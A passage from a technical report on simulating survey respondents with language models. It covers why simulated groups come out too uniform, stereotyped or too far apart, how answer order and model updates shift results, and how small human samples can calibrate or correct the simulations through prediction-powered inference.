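The simulation in the second row makes the same mistake on both questions, but the mistake exaggerates the gap between the two groups when their majorities disagree and erases it when they agree. The simulation in the third row has about the right spread within each group but makes every gap between the groups too small.

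The total spread of answers hides this difference. It is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within groups} + \text{variance between group averages}$$

On question 1, the total variance in the real answers is 0.25, with 0.24 within the groups and 0.01 between them. The simulated answers in the second row also have a total variance of 0.25, but all of it is between the groups, so nobody disagrees with their own group. Both sets of answers split 50/50 nationally, so a tester who looks only at national figures would miss the error.

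*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can make groups' opinions look either too similar or too different. It compared three *base models*, which are raw text predictors, with assistants made from them by *post-training*. Each model gave 100 free-text answers per group to each of 59 Pew questions about the economy, and another language model matched the answers to the survey's options. The six groups included Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and people who call themselves very conservative. On average, the base models' simulated groups were about 70% as far apart as the real groups, while the assistants' groups were about twice as far apart as the real ones.

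The base models' gaps are probably even smaller than that figure. Two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same distribution, split evenly among four options, will differ by about 0.1 in total variation by chance, so some of the measured distance is noise. As for the assistants, four of the six groups were political, and their majorities presumably often disagreed, as they did on question 1.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a working draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), also found exaggerated political gaps. The team had models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, then placed each simulated person on a single scale based on all their answers. Of 27 models, 26 put Democrats and Republicans too far apart, and larger models tended to exaggerate more.

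In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models write opinions on 16 World Values Survey questions for people with different traits. On half the questions, the models took the same side regardless of the person's traits. For example, they always supported video surveillance in public places. Yu's team attributes this to training on human feedback, but didn't test any models without such training.

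The read-out probably matters too. Stated percentages are slightly too even, which pulls every group toward the middle and could be why both parties were too close to an even split in THESEUS. Ratto found that the same models err in both directions, depending on the topic. This also fits the example, because the groups' majorities agree on some topics but not on others.

This explanation accounts for most of the conflicting results, but these studies don't test it directly. A direct test could separate the questions on which two groups' majorities agree from those on which they disagree, then measure the gap between the groups in each set. Any test of group differences should report the variance within groups separately from the gap between them.

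A simulator can also get the direction of the differences wrong. The political scientists who tested GPT-3.5 used regressions to relate people's ratings to their traits. In 48% of cases, the relationship in the simulated data differed significantly from the real one, and in about a third of those cases it had the opposite sign.

Doudkin tested for this *conditioning failure* on three narrowly defined groups whose results had not been published. Predicting the national percentages for every group gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.65 points for the better of the two read-outs. In a later exploratory test with thirty groups, the simulation often ranked the groups roughly correctly on each option, but its overall levels for the options were off by about 4.5 points on average. The groups were also easier to rank because Doudkin chose ones that differed widely.

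A national survey can't reveal conditioning failure, because the national answer is the right one there. In Doudkin's main surveys, asking a model directly for national percentages, with no personas at all, gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for simulated people who ticked options. Matching a national poll is therefore no proof that a panel simulates the people in it. (Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes these unflattering results more credible.)

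### What post-training contributes

Grief-Albert's comparison is good evidence about what causes compression, because each assistant had the same original training as the base model it was paired with. The assistants' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared word pairs, even though the team raised the assistants' sampling temperature to 1.5. The base model's answers were also closer to the real distribution in every pair and for every group.

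When the team asked for a table of percentages instead, the assistants did better in two of the three pairs, and the two models in the smallest pair had nearly equal results. Post-training seems to make a model better at describing opinion but worse at producing a realistic range of opinions.

| Average total variation distance | Simulated answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
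| Their post-trained versions | 0.37 to 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.14 |
| Uniform guess | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The base models did only about as well as a uniform guess on this measure, but they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance. More importantly, they captured some of the real pattern of differences among the groups. The rank correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the assistants.

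Grief-Albert's team suggests that post-training gives the model one main character, a helpful assistant, which then imitates a Democrat or a Protestant. All the simulated people would then resemble the assistant. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes the model favour its most likely outputs, whatever character it plays. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

The prompts may also have contributed. The base models continued an interview, whereas the assistants were instructed to respond as a person with the stated trait would, which invites a typical answer. Doudkin's results suggest that this isn't the main cause, since removing a request for "typical and plausible" answers from the persona prompt didn't change the number of empty options.

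It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models, because their developers don't release the base versions. The largest model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters. For now, a user who needs varied written replies has reason to try a base model.

### Groups as outsiders describe them

A simulated group can have a realistic split of answers and still express opinions that the real group's members wouldn't recognise as their own. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that this follows from the training data. Web text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability, and when it does mention an identity, the writer may well be outside that group.

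To test this, they asked 3,200 Americans open-ended questions. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The team then had four models from 2023 answer as members of 16 groups, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to each group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

When asked what life in America is like for the group they were portraying, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 combinations of model and measure for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. White people rarely comment on being White, so much of the text that mentions it probably comes from others. On political questions, the result for White people mostly disappeared, but the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were still closer to the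 imitations in most comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it focused on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

When prompts used names such as Darnell Pierre instead of stating race and gender, the simulated answers were usually closer to those of real Black men and women. The names made less difference for White men and women.

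Wang and colleagues also found that nearly every simulated group was more uniform than the real one. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three points of a five-point scale. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4's answers became incoherent but were still less varied than people's.

All four of Wang's models had further training as assistants, which is a more likely cause of this flattening than the standard training loss, the team's explanation. That loss rewards the model for predicting likely text, but it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare answers. Grief-Albert's base models learned mainly from that loss and gave much more varied answers.

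In political surveys, the stereotyped answer is often the party's position. Shor's team found that simulated answers depended heavily on the respondent's party and reflected other traits much less accurately. On average across the 30 policy questions, GPT-3.5's estimate of support was off by 10 points for all respondents together, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. Every model they compared had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

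The draft also concludes, with only partial support from its figures, that models do badly with rare groups such as Black Republicans. GPT-3.5's average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29 points). It picked the majority side less often for Black Republicans, on 50% of the questions compared with 83% for White Republicans, though the survey included only 121 Black Republicans.

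The most direct check is to collect answers from members of the group and guesses from outsiders, as Wang's team did. If the simulation is closer to the guesses than to the members' answers, it is repeating a common belief about the group. An easier check is to replace the group label with a name or another detail and see how much the answers change.

### Answer order, wording and model version

Survey researchers know that people's answers depend somewhat on the order of the options. The effect can be much larger in language models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models and read the answers from token probabilities. They tried the options in different orders and measured

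$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{model chooses the option labelled A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where k is the number of options. Averaged over all the orders, a model that responds only to the content would choose A exactly 1/k of the time. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in the small ones.

Averaging the answers over the different orders made the base models' distributions almost uniform on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census results, but its answers were closer to them than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. The models had no persona, and questions about one's own sex or health insurance have no sensible answer for a language model, so this tests the method of reading out answers more than it tests a simulator.

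The team found the same pattern on the opinion questions that Santurkar's and Durmus's teams had used. A model's alignment score with a group depended largely on how evenly the group's answers were spread. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar's team had found poorly represented, had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital-status groups. A model can therefore seem biased against a group because its predictions are too evenly spread for every group.

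Wording has similar effects. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared question changes known to influence people with typing errors. For Llama 2 7B, changing the order of the options scored 25 on the study's index of change, while typing errors scored about 2 or less. For the 13B version, the figures were 46 and 12. On questions that test whether respondents tend to agree with any statement, the two versions' answers shifted in opposite directions, so a correction for one would make the other worse.

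The order of a persona's traits can matter too. Shor's team gave GPT-3.5 the same information about 200 people in 100 different orders. The lowest and highest estimates of support differed by 10 points on the average question, and by 20 points on whether to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. But these are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation across orders averaged only about 2 points. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, which the team could have measured by repeating the same order.

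The model can change even when the user changes nothing. The political scientists who tested GPT-3.5 ran one of their prompts in April 2023 and again in June and July. The June ratings were not clearly different from April's. By July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler, and nobody outside the company could tell why.

A user can expose these effects by shuffling the options and traits, rewording the questions and running everything again. Averaging over the shuffled versions removes a preference for one position, but Dominguez-Olmedo's results show that the averaged answers may still contain little information about the group. To detect shifts caused by updates, the user can repeat a fixed set of test questions whenever the model changes.

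### What 500 personal answers leave unfixed

Many of these faults seem to come from giving the model too little information about the people it simulates. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* tests whether detailed personal data fixes these faults. It gives GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compares the resulting digital twins with the real people in 19 new preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes.

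| Information in the prompt | Individual accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of personal answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Compared with demographic traits alone, the personal answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With demographics only, their twins might both answer 3. With full data, the twins might answer 3 and 5. The two people are then in the right order, but each twin is still one point off.

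The twins' answers were distorted in five ways. The twins differed too little from one another, with a smaller standard deviation than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied too much on demographics, so their answers were closer to the demographics-only version's than to the real people's. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education or moderate political views. They leaned toward certain opinions, such as trust in other people and acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They were also too rational and well informed, with near-perfect scores on factual questions that real people often got wrong.

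The twins' group averages were also far off, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. A random sample of n people typically misses the true average by about 1/√n standard deviations, so surveying about eight randomly chosen people would have been as accurate.

Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do better overall. Summarizing the personal data to about a tenth of its length worked about as well as using the full answers, so the amount of text was not the limiting factor. A builder can test whether personal data is worth collecting by running the same questions with the full profile, with demographics only and with no information at all. If the three sets of answers are nearly the same, the extra data has little effect on the model's output.

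The researchers identified the five distortions in an exploratory analysis, though they had preregistered the outcomes and the basic accuracy measures. Knowledge of a published experiment can also make the twins seem more realistic than they are. The twins reproduced a well-known result on how default options influence people's choices, but not a similar effect in a newly designed study.

### Stable but wrong

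A simulator that gives the same result every time can look reliable. But repeated runs reveal only one of the two parts of its error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

More runs shrink the second term and leave the bias as it was.

*Consistently Wrong*, a post on the blog of a German research centre (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues compared three human samples with 21 synthetic datasets they generated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Their survey covered plant-based meat alternatives and ran in three weekly waves. The human and synthetic data together contained 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

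Respondents that a model produced in one batch were fairly unstable, with an average pass rate of 0.59 on tests of consistency between waves. Building them one after another raised this to 0.75. Creating a varied set of personas and then expanding it into a larger sample raised it to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, so the better procedures had mostly improved the simulation's internal consistency.

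Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, while product perceptions and relationships between variables changed more. A client who sees the same market shares three weeks in a row shouldn't assume that the reasons behind them are equally stable, let alone correct. Only a comparison with human answers can reveal bias.

### What a few real answers can fix

These studies did not give simulators a group's real answer shares and then check for each fault, so the effect of few-shot context is partly inferred. It should help most with stereotypes and with gaps of the wrong size, because the known answers show where the group departs from expectations. In Meister's benchmark, providing five real distributions corrected much of the stereotype that Democrats are bookish. But few-shot context may not help all groups equally. In Simmons and Savinov's tests, more known ratings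 improved predictions for White Americans but not for Black Americans.

The known shares of a group that gave each answer also show how divided the group tends to be, which could help a model that estimates percentages. They help much less if the model picks the most likely answer for every simulated person. Similarly, the twins' 500 answers improved the ranking of people, but the simulated answers still varied too little from person to person. A few known answers also can't prevent a prompted model from being affected by the order of the options or giving different answers after an update.

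GPO avoids some of these faults because its language model never answers as a member of the group and its softmax gives every option some probability. But with very little context, GPO understates the differences between groups, because its predictions stay close to the average of its training groups.

| Fault | Likely cause | Check | Effect of few-shot context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers too uniform or missing | most likely answer for every persona; post-training | count empty options; compare variance within groups | small, unless the model states percentages |
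| Gaps too wide, too narrow or reversed | majority answers; weak or wrong use of the group label | measure signed gaps; compare with the national result | probably helps, if the known questions are related |
| Group described as outsiders see it | training text about the group, not by it | compare with members' answers and outsiders' guesses | often helps, but unevenly |
| Result depends on order, wording or version | position bias; model updates | shuffle, reword and rerun | little or none |
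| Distortions despite detailed data | strong pull of the model's default answers | compare full, demographic and empty profiles | improves ranking more than level or spread |
| Stable but wrong | the same bias in every run | compare with people, not with earlier runs | helps only if it reduces the bias |

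## Getting the most from a small human sample

A *pilot sample* is a small set of fresh human answers that a builder collects for a simulator, such as answers to ten questions from each of 200 people. The builder can put these answers in the prompt as few-shot context, fine-tune a model on them, or use them to correct the output of an unchanged simulator.

The best choice depends mainly on whether the people in the sample answered the question the user cares about. If they did and are a random sample of the group, their answers give an unbiased estimate, and the simulator can at best make it more precise. If they didn't, the builder has to assume that what their answers to the ten known questions show about the group, or about the simulator's errors, also holds for the new question.

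### Calibrating predictions for new questions

For a new question, one option is to learn how the simulator's shares usually differ from real ones and correct for the difference. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) do this with a regression in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. In their example, a language model predicts shares of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20, 0) for the four answers to a question about trust in doctors and nurses, and the real shares are (0.25, 0.50, 0.10, 0.15). This gives four training pairs, the first of which is 0.60 and 0.25. The team fits the regression to many such pairs, applies it to each predicted share for a new question, and rescales the results to add up to one.

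The team tried several types of regression. The simplest possible version is a straight line:

$$p' = \frac{1}{K} + b\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where K is the number of options. With b = 1 the prediction stays as it was, and with b = 0 it becomes a uniform guess. Fitted to the example alone, b is about 0.11, and the prediction becomes roughly (0.29, 0.24, 0.24, 0.22). The second and third options still get equal shares, although five times as many people chose the second, because the regression sees only the predicted share and not what the option says. Calibration of this kind can fix overconfidence but can't tell which of two equally rated options is really more popular.

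Kambhatla's team tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a worldwide survey of attitudes to science and health. Calibration improved the alignment score in 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and read-out, and the average gain was 16.3 points out of 100. Most of that gain came from repairing poor read-outs. These are averages for the five main models, with no group named in the prompt:

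| Read-out | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers to reworded prompts | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Five answers to the same prompt | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Stated percentages | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A user who already asks for a table of percentages should therefore expect a gain of about five points, and some of that may have little to do with the model. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and read-out had exactly the same score after calibration, 80.3 out of 100. Most likely, the regression gave the model's output no weight and assigned every option an equal share. The paper doesn't report the score of a uniform guess, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

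The team found that one to ten examples were usually enough, which makes sense if the regression mostly learns how much to flatten the model's predictions. But each example is a group's full answer distribution on one question, so a single one may take hundreds of interviews. The 200 people answering ten questions would supply ten examples for the whole group, though the examples for any subgroup would be much noisier.

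Using one regression for all groups also improves predictions for some groups and worsens them for others. With stated percentages, the average score for Central Africa rose from 0.70 to 0.81, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The loss was largest where the model had been most accurate. Llama 3.2 90B's score for Australia and New Zealand dropped from 0.95 to 0.84. A builder should compare scores before and after calibration for every group that matters, and keep the uncalibrated prediction where it was already good.

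As an alternative, Kambhatla's team put five of the same examples in the prompt. On the Wellcome questions, this raised the average score for stated percentages from 0.82 to 0.86 when the prompt named no group, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 when it named one. Calibration reached 0.87 or 0.88 in both cases. But the examples came from randomly chosen groups and questions, so most of them described people other than the group in the prompt. The test therefore provides little evidence about few-shot prompts made from a group's own answers. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reports that the strongest current models gain substantially from real answers to the same survey.

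An organisation with a large archive of past survey answers can learn a richer correction. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, a report from the Montreal research centre GERAD, Jiang and Liu (2026) predict the average human answer to a question. They have GPT-4o answer it as 50 different people, then feed all 50 answers and an embedding of the question into a small neural network trained on past questions with known human averages. The 50 answers contain information that their mean loses. On a five-point scale, the mean is 3 whether every simulated person picks 3 or half pick 1 and half pick 5, but the simulator's error may be quite different in the two cases.

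The method roughly halved the average error, measured here in answer steps:

| Test data | GPT-4o, uncorrected | Network without simulated answers | Network with their mean | Network with all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| OpinionQA | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| School mathematics questions | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

On OpinionQA, about half of the improvement came from the past questions alone, since a network given no simulated answers already had an error of 0.47. The simulated answers contributed the rest, and they accounted for nearly all of the gain on Twin-2K-500. The method also did better than fine-tuning a small open model on the same questions. But it needs many past questions. The training sets contained 80% of 105 to 411 questions, so ten questions from one pilot sample would not be enough. It also predicts only the average answer,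 not the share of people who would choose each answer.

### Prediction-powered inference

When the pilot respondents have answered the question of interest, *prediction-powered inference* can combine their answers with the simulator's predictions. The builder runs the simulator on two sets of people: the pilot respondents, whose real answers are available, and a much larger set of profiles from the same population. The gap between real and predicted answers in the pilot sample then serves as an estimate of the simulator's bias:

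$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{large}} + \left(\bar y_{\text{pilot}} - \bar f_{\text{pilot}}\right)$$

Here f stands for predicted answers, y for real ones, and the bar for an average. Suppose the simulator predicts that 62% of the large set agree with a policy. For the 200 pilot respondents, it predicts 60% agreement, but 51% actually agree. It overestimates agreement in the pilot by nine points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 62 − 9 = 53%.

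The same sum can be reordered as 51 + (62 − 60) = 53. The estimate starts from the human answers and adds two points because the simulator predicts slightly less support in the pilot sample than in the population. If the simulator overestimated everyone's support by another 20 points, both of its figures would rise equally and the estimate would still be 53%. The method is therefore safe to use with a biased simulator, but it improves the estimate only slightly because it relies entirely on the simulator's ability to tell which people are more likely to agree, and simulators are poor at that.

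*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the method as suited to a small sample with both real answers and predictions, alongside a much larger sample with predictions alone. Both samples have to represent the same population. If the pilot respondents came from a city and the large sample from the whole country, the two-point difference would reflect both chance imbalance and real differences between city and country, and the correction could introduce a bias that the human average didn't have.

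The plain correction can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose the simulator gives yes-or-no answers that are as varied as the real ones, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two. The corrected estimate then has 1.4 times the variance of the pilot average, so the 200 interviews are worth only about 143. The remedy is to give the adjustment a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{large}} - \bar f_{\text{pilot}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

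This value of λ is best when the large set is very large. In the example it is 0.3, and the estimate becomes 51.6%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that a correction tuned this way is at least as precise as the human sample alone when samples are large. In a small pilot sample, λ is only an estimate, so this isn't guaranteed.

### How many interviews a simulator can save

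With the best weight and a very large synthetic sample, n interviews are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between people's real answers and the simulator's predictions for them.

| Correlation | Worth of 200 interviews |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error shrinks from about 6.9 points to 6.6, however many simulated people the builder adds. The digital twins, each given 500 answers from one person, reached an average correlation of only 0.20, which would make 200 interviews about as precise as 208 without the correction. Verasight's estimate for its 15,000 interviews implies a price of roughly 4.50 dollars each, so 20 more real respondents would cost about 90 dollars. For a short online survey, the staff time for the correction may cost more than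 the interviews it saves. The correction makes more sense where each interview is expensive, as with long interviews or hard-to-reach groups.

Larger gains in precision are possible. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports one setting where language model predictions improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by nearly 50%. By the formula above, that gain would require a correlation of about 0.58. But these were trials rather than opinion surveys, and researchers running trials may know things about each participant that predict the outcome well.

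The predictions can also come from ordinary statistical models. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), random forests and other such models predicted individual answers better than four language models did on all three outcomes. Like Huang and Lee's regression, these models were trained on real answers, so using one requires an earlier survey with the same question, or enough pilot respondents to train the model on some and correct its predictions with the rest.

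*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures a simulator's value as the size of the random human sample that would have the same average squared error. If a simulated percentage is typically about five points off and opinion is evenly split, the simulator is as accurate as a sample of 0.25/0.05² = 100 people. Under the best weighting, this number adds to the size of the human sample, so 200 interviews combined with the simulator would be as accurate as 300 interviews.

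That sounds far better than 220, but it requires knowing how large the simulator's errors usually are on similar questions, and it offers no protection when the error on the current question is unusually large. The simulator in the example was nine points off in the pilot sample. THESEUS, Verasight's most elaborate simulation, had an average error of 6.6 points, which by this measure makes it equivalent to a sample of at most 57 people.

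Adding more simulators helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and simulators that agree may share the same error. Suppose each simulator is as accurate as a survey of 50 people, and half of its squared error is common to all of them. Averaging can remove at most the other half, so even a thousand simulators would be no more accurate than a survey of 100 people.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and correction on the same 74 people

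*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the three uses most directly. It uses a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. A random 74 of them (5%) served as the pilot sample, and the other 1,392 as the test sample. The simulators received each person's demographic traits, thinking style, sources of information and feelings about the pandemic.

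The main outcome was *discernment*, a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. For structural fidelity, the team checked whether 12 traits were related to discernment in the same way among simulated people as among real people. For marginal fidelity, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment. For individual fidelity, they measured the correlation between people's real and simulated scores.

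| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five pilot respondents in the prompt, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five pilot respondents in the prompt, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
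| Fine-tuned, answers from a classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The best method fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the pilot sample and added a *classifier head*, a layer that outputs a probability for each answer. The same model did much worse when it wrote its answers as text. The classifier's result is encouraging for such a small sample, but it clearly led only on marginal fidelity. On the other two measures, its margins of error overlap with those of the prompt that asked about one claim at a time and used no human answers. Each method also ran only once, on one survey and one draw of 74 people.

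Few-shot examples of five individuals' answers brought the distribution of discernment closer to the real one, especially when the model rated all the claims together. But they weakened structural fidelity in the better-performing prompt, where the model rated claims one at a time. Giving the model a group's answer shares, as GPO and Meister's prompts do, might work differently.

Choi's team applied prediction-powered inference to the average ratings. For false claims, the true average was 2.04 on the four-point scale. The correction considerably improved the most biased simulator's estimate, from 1.77 to 2.12, but worsened the most accurate prompt's estimate, from 2.02 to 2.11. All four prompted simulators ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, although they had started far apart. This is almost certainly because λ was close to zero, which made each corrected estimate little more than the average of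 the 74 people.

The correction failed entirely for the fine-tuned models. They had trained on the pilot sample and partly memorised it, so their bias on those people appeared near zero. The correction moved one model's estimate for the false claims only from 1.57 to 1.58. Anyone who wants to combine correction with fine-tuning or few-shot examples has to use different people for the correction.

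The best simulator's structural score was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.65. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a pilot sample of 74 would include only about 11 conservatives.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches. According to Choi's team, it concludes that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement one another. Gligorić's slides on the study, *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, illustrate this with a US government survey of what people ate the day before. The researchers fine-tuned a model on an earlier wave of the survey and used it to simulate a later one. They then corrected the result with a few real answers from the later wave, which came from different people than the training data.

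In the slides, the corrected average was within 5% of the true one. With 100 real respondents and 10,000 simulated ones, the effective sample size rose by about 15%, equivalent to interviewing 115 people. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. It isn't higher because a simulator given only a person's profile can't account for differences between people who share that profile. On one slide, women in their late sixties with the same weight, ethnicity and diet reported anything from about 500 to 2,500 calories a day.

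### Choosing whom to ask and what to ask next

A builder who has not yet collected the sample can also try to make each interview more informative. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, propose *adaptive group elicitation*, which chooses both the questions and the respondents as it goes. (Here "elicitation" means getting answers from people, not from a model.) It uses a language model fine-tuned to predict a person's next answer from earlier ones, and a *graph neural network*, which links people to their traits and answers and fills in missing answers from those of similar people. Each round has four steps:

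1. Choose the question whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about a set of target questions.
2. Group similar people into clusters and pick the person at the centre of each.
3. Put the question to those people only.
4. Let the network fill in everyone else's answer, and start again with the enlarged record.

The measure in the first step is the *expected information gain* of a question x:

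$$\text{gain}(x) = \sum_{v} \Big( H_v - \mathbb{E}\big[H_v \text{ after } v \text{ answers } x\big] \Big)$$

where H_v is the entropy of the predictions for person v on the target questions. If a person is equally likely to say yes or no to a target question, the entropy is 1 bit. If either answer to x would make the prediction 90% certain, the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits, and asking x would gain 0.53.

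The team tested the method on the Cooperative Election Study, OpinionQA and Twin-2K-500, training on respondents from the American South and testing on those from the West. In each round, the method put one question to 10%, 30% or 50% of the respondents, then predicted everyone's answers to five target questions that nobody had answered. It beat all the baselines on all three datasets. On the election study, with 10% asked per round, its accuracy was 17.1% higher than the best baseline's after one round and 12.6% higher after four.

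Filling in the missing answers helped more than choosing the questions well. Having the language model fill them in for each person separately didn't reliably help, so the links between similar people seem to matter. Planning several questions ahead hardly helped at all. Asking more people also helped surprisingly little overall. In the test of planning methods, accuracy after four rounds was 48.8% with a tenth of the people asked and 50.7% with half of them. But for the 5% of people whose answers were hardest to infer, it rose from 32% to 56%.

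These figures measure how often the method predicts an individual's answer correctly, which doesn't show that it accurately estimates the share of a group giving each answer. The ablation on respondent selection compares surveying the chosen people with surveying nobody, not with surveying a random sample of the same size, which a pollster would otherwise use. People at the centres of clusters are not a random sample, so the raw average of their answers may misrepresent the group.

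A pollster can avoid that last problem by choosing people at random but with unequal probabilities. Gligorić suggests concentrating interviews where the model is least confident. The correction remains valid if the pollster records each person's chance of selection and weights their answer by the inverse of that chance.

### Which use to choose

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no minimum sample size that works for every survey, because the number needed depends on the response rate, how much opinions vary, how well the sample overlaps with the population and which subgroup the user cares about. The sizes below are rough guides for a simple random sample and a yes-or-no question.

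| Human sample | The question was in the survey | The question is new |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 people (margin of error above 10 points) | report the human share with its margin | use the group's shares on related questions as few-shot context, and treat the result as a guess |
| 100 to 500 people (10 to 4 points) | correct the human share if the correlation is at least 0.3; otherwise report it alone | compare few-shot context with calibration on held-out questions |
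| Over 500 people (under 4 points) | report the human share alone, unless interviews are very expensive | as above, or fine-tune if the user needs whole simulated respondents |
| An archive of a hundred or more past questions | use past errors to judge what the simulator is worth | train a correction on the archive |

A builder can estimate the correlation by running the simulator on the pilot respondents before paying for anything else. With 200 respondents, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.14 in either direction, so a result of 0.1 is no reason to use the simulator. A pilot of fewer than about 100 people is hardly large enough to both fine-tune a model and test it.

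It is better to report the human sample alone when it is already precise enough for the decision, when the simulator barely distinguishes supporters from opponents, or when no large set of profiles from the same population is available. The same applies to a subgroup of only a dozen respondents, which is too few to check the correction. A wide margin of error around the human answers, or a regression that also uses data from similar groups, then reflects the uncertainty better than a precise-looking simulated figure.

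## Putting a simulator to use

Some uses need more answers than any human sample could supply. Training a language model by reinforcement learning is one, because every answer the model tries needs a score. In APPA, published in April 2026, Srewa and colleagues use their PluralLLM predictor in place of groups of people while training another language model. The predictor also fills gaps in the survey data, since each country in GlobalOpinionQA answered only some of the questions.

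### Simulated groups as the reward in APPA

Training starts from a small chat model that the team has already fine-tuned on the most common answer across all groups. It then repeats five steps:

1. The model answers a batch of survey questions by writing a share for each option.
2. A server sends the questions and the model's answers to every group.
3. Each group gives the predictor a few of its own survey answers as few-shot context, and the predictor outputs a target distribution for each question.
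4. The group scores the model's answer by its closeness to the target and returns only the score, so its survey answers stay private.
5. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to increase it.

Closeness is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence for countries and 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance for US groups. It makes up 85% of the reward, and correct formatting makes up the other 15%. The predictor's weights are frozen and the same for every group, so only the few-shot context distinguishes one group from another.

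The prompt is about what a typical group would choose and doesn't name a specific group, so the model gives one answer to each question, which all the groups score. When the groups disagree, training can only find a compromise, which depends on how the server combines their scores.

It could take their average, or it could take the minimum, so that only the worst-served group counts. APPA instead gives each group a weight that depends on its past scores. If r̄ is a group's average score in the current batch, the server keeps a running history h and turns it into a weight α:

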